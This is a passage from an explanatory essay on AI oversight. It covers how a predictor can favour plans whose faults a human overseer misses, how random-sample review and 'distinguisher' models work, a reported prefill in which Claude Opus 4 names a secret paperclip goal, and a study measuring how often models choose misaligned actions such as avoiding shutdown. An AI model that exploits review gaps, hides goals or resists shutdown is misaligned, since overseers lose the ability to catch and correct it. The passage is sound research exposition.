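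Having Hugh check the chosen plan works only if he can judge it. He might miss a permanent login hidden in a thousand pages of settings, and Arthur may choose a plan whose faults Hugh tends to miss, because Arthur picks the one with the highest predicted approval. The check corrects the mistake of predicting someone else's verdict instead of Hugh's, but it doesn't make Hugh better at spotting faults.

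Hugh also can't check every decision if Arthur makes thousands a day. He could review all the irreversible ones and a random sample of the rest. If he reviewed 1% of the small decisions, a bias that affected all of them would come up for review after about 100 decisions on average. A contractor who needed only one bad decision would escape review 99% of the time. Random sampling is therefore better suited to catching the AI reviewer's constant preference for speed than to catching a single theft.

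### When the overseer leaves or the forms change

Counterfactual oversight needs an overseer who stays available and competent, and frequent reviews if conditions change quickly. Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* explores how a system might run without the overseer for a day at a time. Each morning, the predictor trains on human verdicts about cases from earlier days. A separate model, the "distinguisher", learns to tell training cases from cases seen in use. If the distinguisher puts the probability that a new case doesn't belong with the training data above 99%, the system stops and warns the user.

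New cases always differ in some way, so any case that includes a calendar would trigger the warning. Putting a false date on the case wouldn't help either. Christiano doesn't know what the predictor should do if the label gives 29 November but the sun's position indicates 30 November. A date that helps identify Hugh's old verdicts therefore also makes today's form look unfamiliar.

Christiano suggests having another model invent realistic cases for the coming day so that the human can rate them in advance. A "censor" would hide details that nobody could invent beforehand, such as a message that the Pope signs cryptographically each morning. He calls the scheme "not very good" and offers it only as evidence that the problem isn't impossible.

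The distinguisher might still be useful by itself. The immaculate assessments that misled Arthur would look unlike any form Hugh had rated, so the hospital could have Hugh rate them instead of trusting the predicted rating. A contractor could avoid this by making his forms look ordinary, but they would then lack the unusual thoroughness that made the predictor favour him.

### Predicting an AI character on purpose

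These remedies all try to keep the prediction on a human, but developers could instead choose an AI character as the judge, specify its values carefully and train the model to predict that character. An AI could easily write a forty-page assessment in two minutes. If the AI's prior in the worked example were 24% instead of about 1%, the AI would get about 96% of the weight on such a page and the manipulator about 4%.

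Hubinger and colleagues argue against predicting AIs at all, because the predicted systems may not be safe. They prefer to predict the most useful things that humans might write. They also consider prompts that describe a world in which any powerful AI is likely to be well behaved. Writing such a prompt requires some idea of how to build a safe AI, which a developer could use to build one directly, although the prompt might still describe better cooperation or more testing than the real world is likely to have. They recommend these prompts mainly as a fallback, in case the model predicts an AI despite efforts to prevent it.

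The persona selection model suggests that predicting an AI character instead of a human could be reasonable, since a chat model already predicts one, the Assistant. The model's training text affects how it predicts the Assistant will behave. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by naming paperclips, the standard goal of runaway machines in discussions of AI risk. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model drew on AI characters in its training text. They recommend adding better AI characters to that text.

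In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by comparing four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary web text, and another received the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text, such as news articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly.

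The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the "article" questions, which came from sources such as blog posts and podcasts. The researchers wrote no documents for the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

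| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions that the documents did not cover. The bad examples had much less effect. Random choices would score 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% doesn't show that the model had come to prefer misaligned actions. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good examples worked better than removing AI discussion because many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, while the filtered model had seen almost nothing about such choices.

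Part of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so a description doesn't simply make the finished assistant resemble it.

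The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. Post-trained models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when they had been trained on the examples throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when the examples came only in the last 1% or so of training. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on such documents. Training on them lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

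The models were small and chose between two written options, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each kind of text. The added documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, so developers would still need something like inoculation prompting when they fine-tune on flawed examples. The experiment measured what an AI character would do, not how it would rate somebody else's plans or whether its ratings would match Hugh's.

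That last gap matters most for Arthur. In the example with the 24% prior, the predictor settles on an AI that approves plans like the overnight copy far more often than Hugh does. The AI could be honest and well-meaning and still care less than Hugh about allergy lists. Its developers could instruct it to estimate Hugh's verdict instead of giving its own. But it would then need evidence about Hugh, and the hospital would again have to make sure the evidence came from him.

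An AI character has practical advantages as the intended judge. If the judge were the Assistant, signs in a chat model's context that the writer is an AI would point to the right source, and activation capping would help keep the model in that character. Persona vectors could reveal some changes in the character after fine-tuning. But a prediction of Hugh can be compared with what Hugh says. A specified character doesn't exist outside the model, so the only way to find out whether it is the right judge is to show its ratings to a person.
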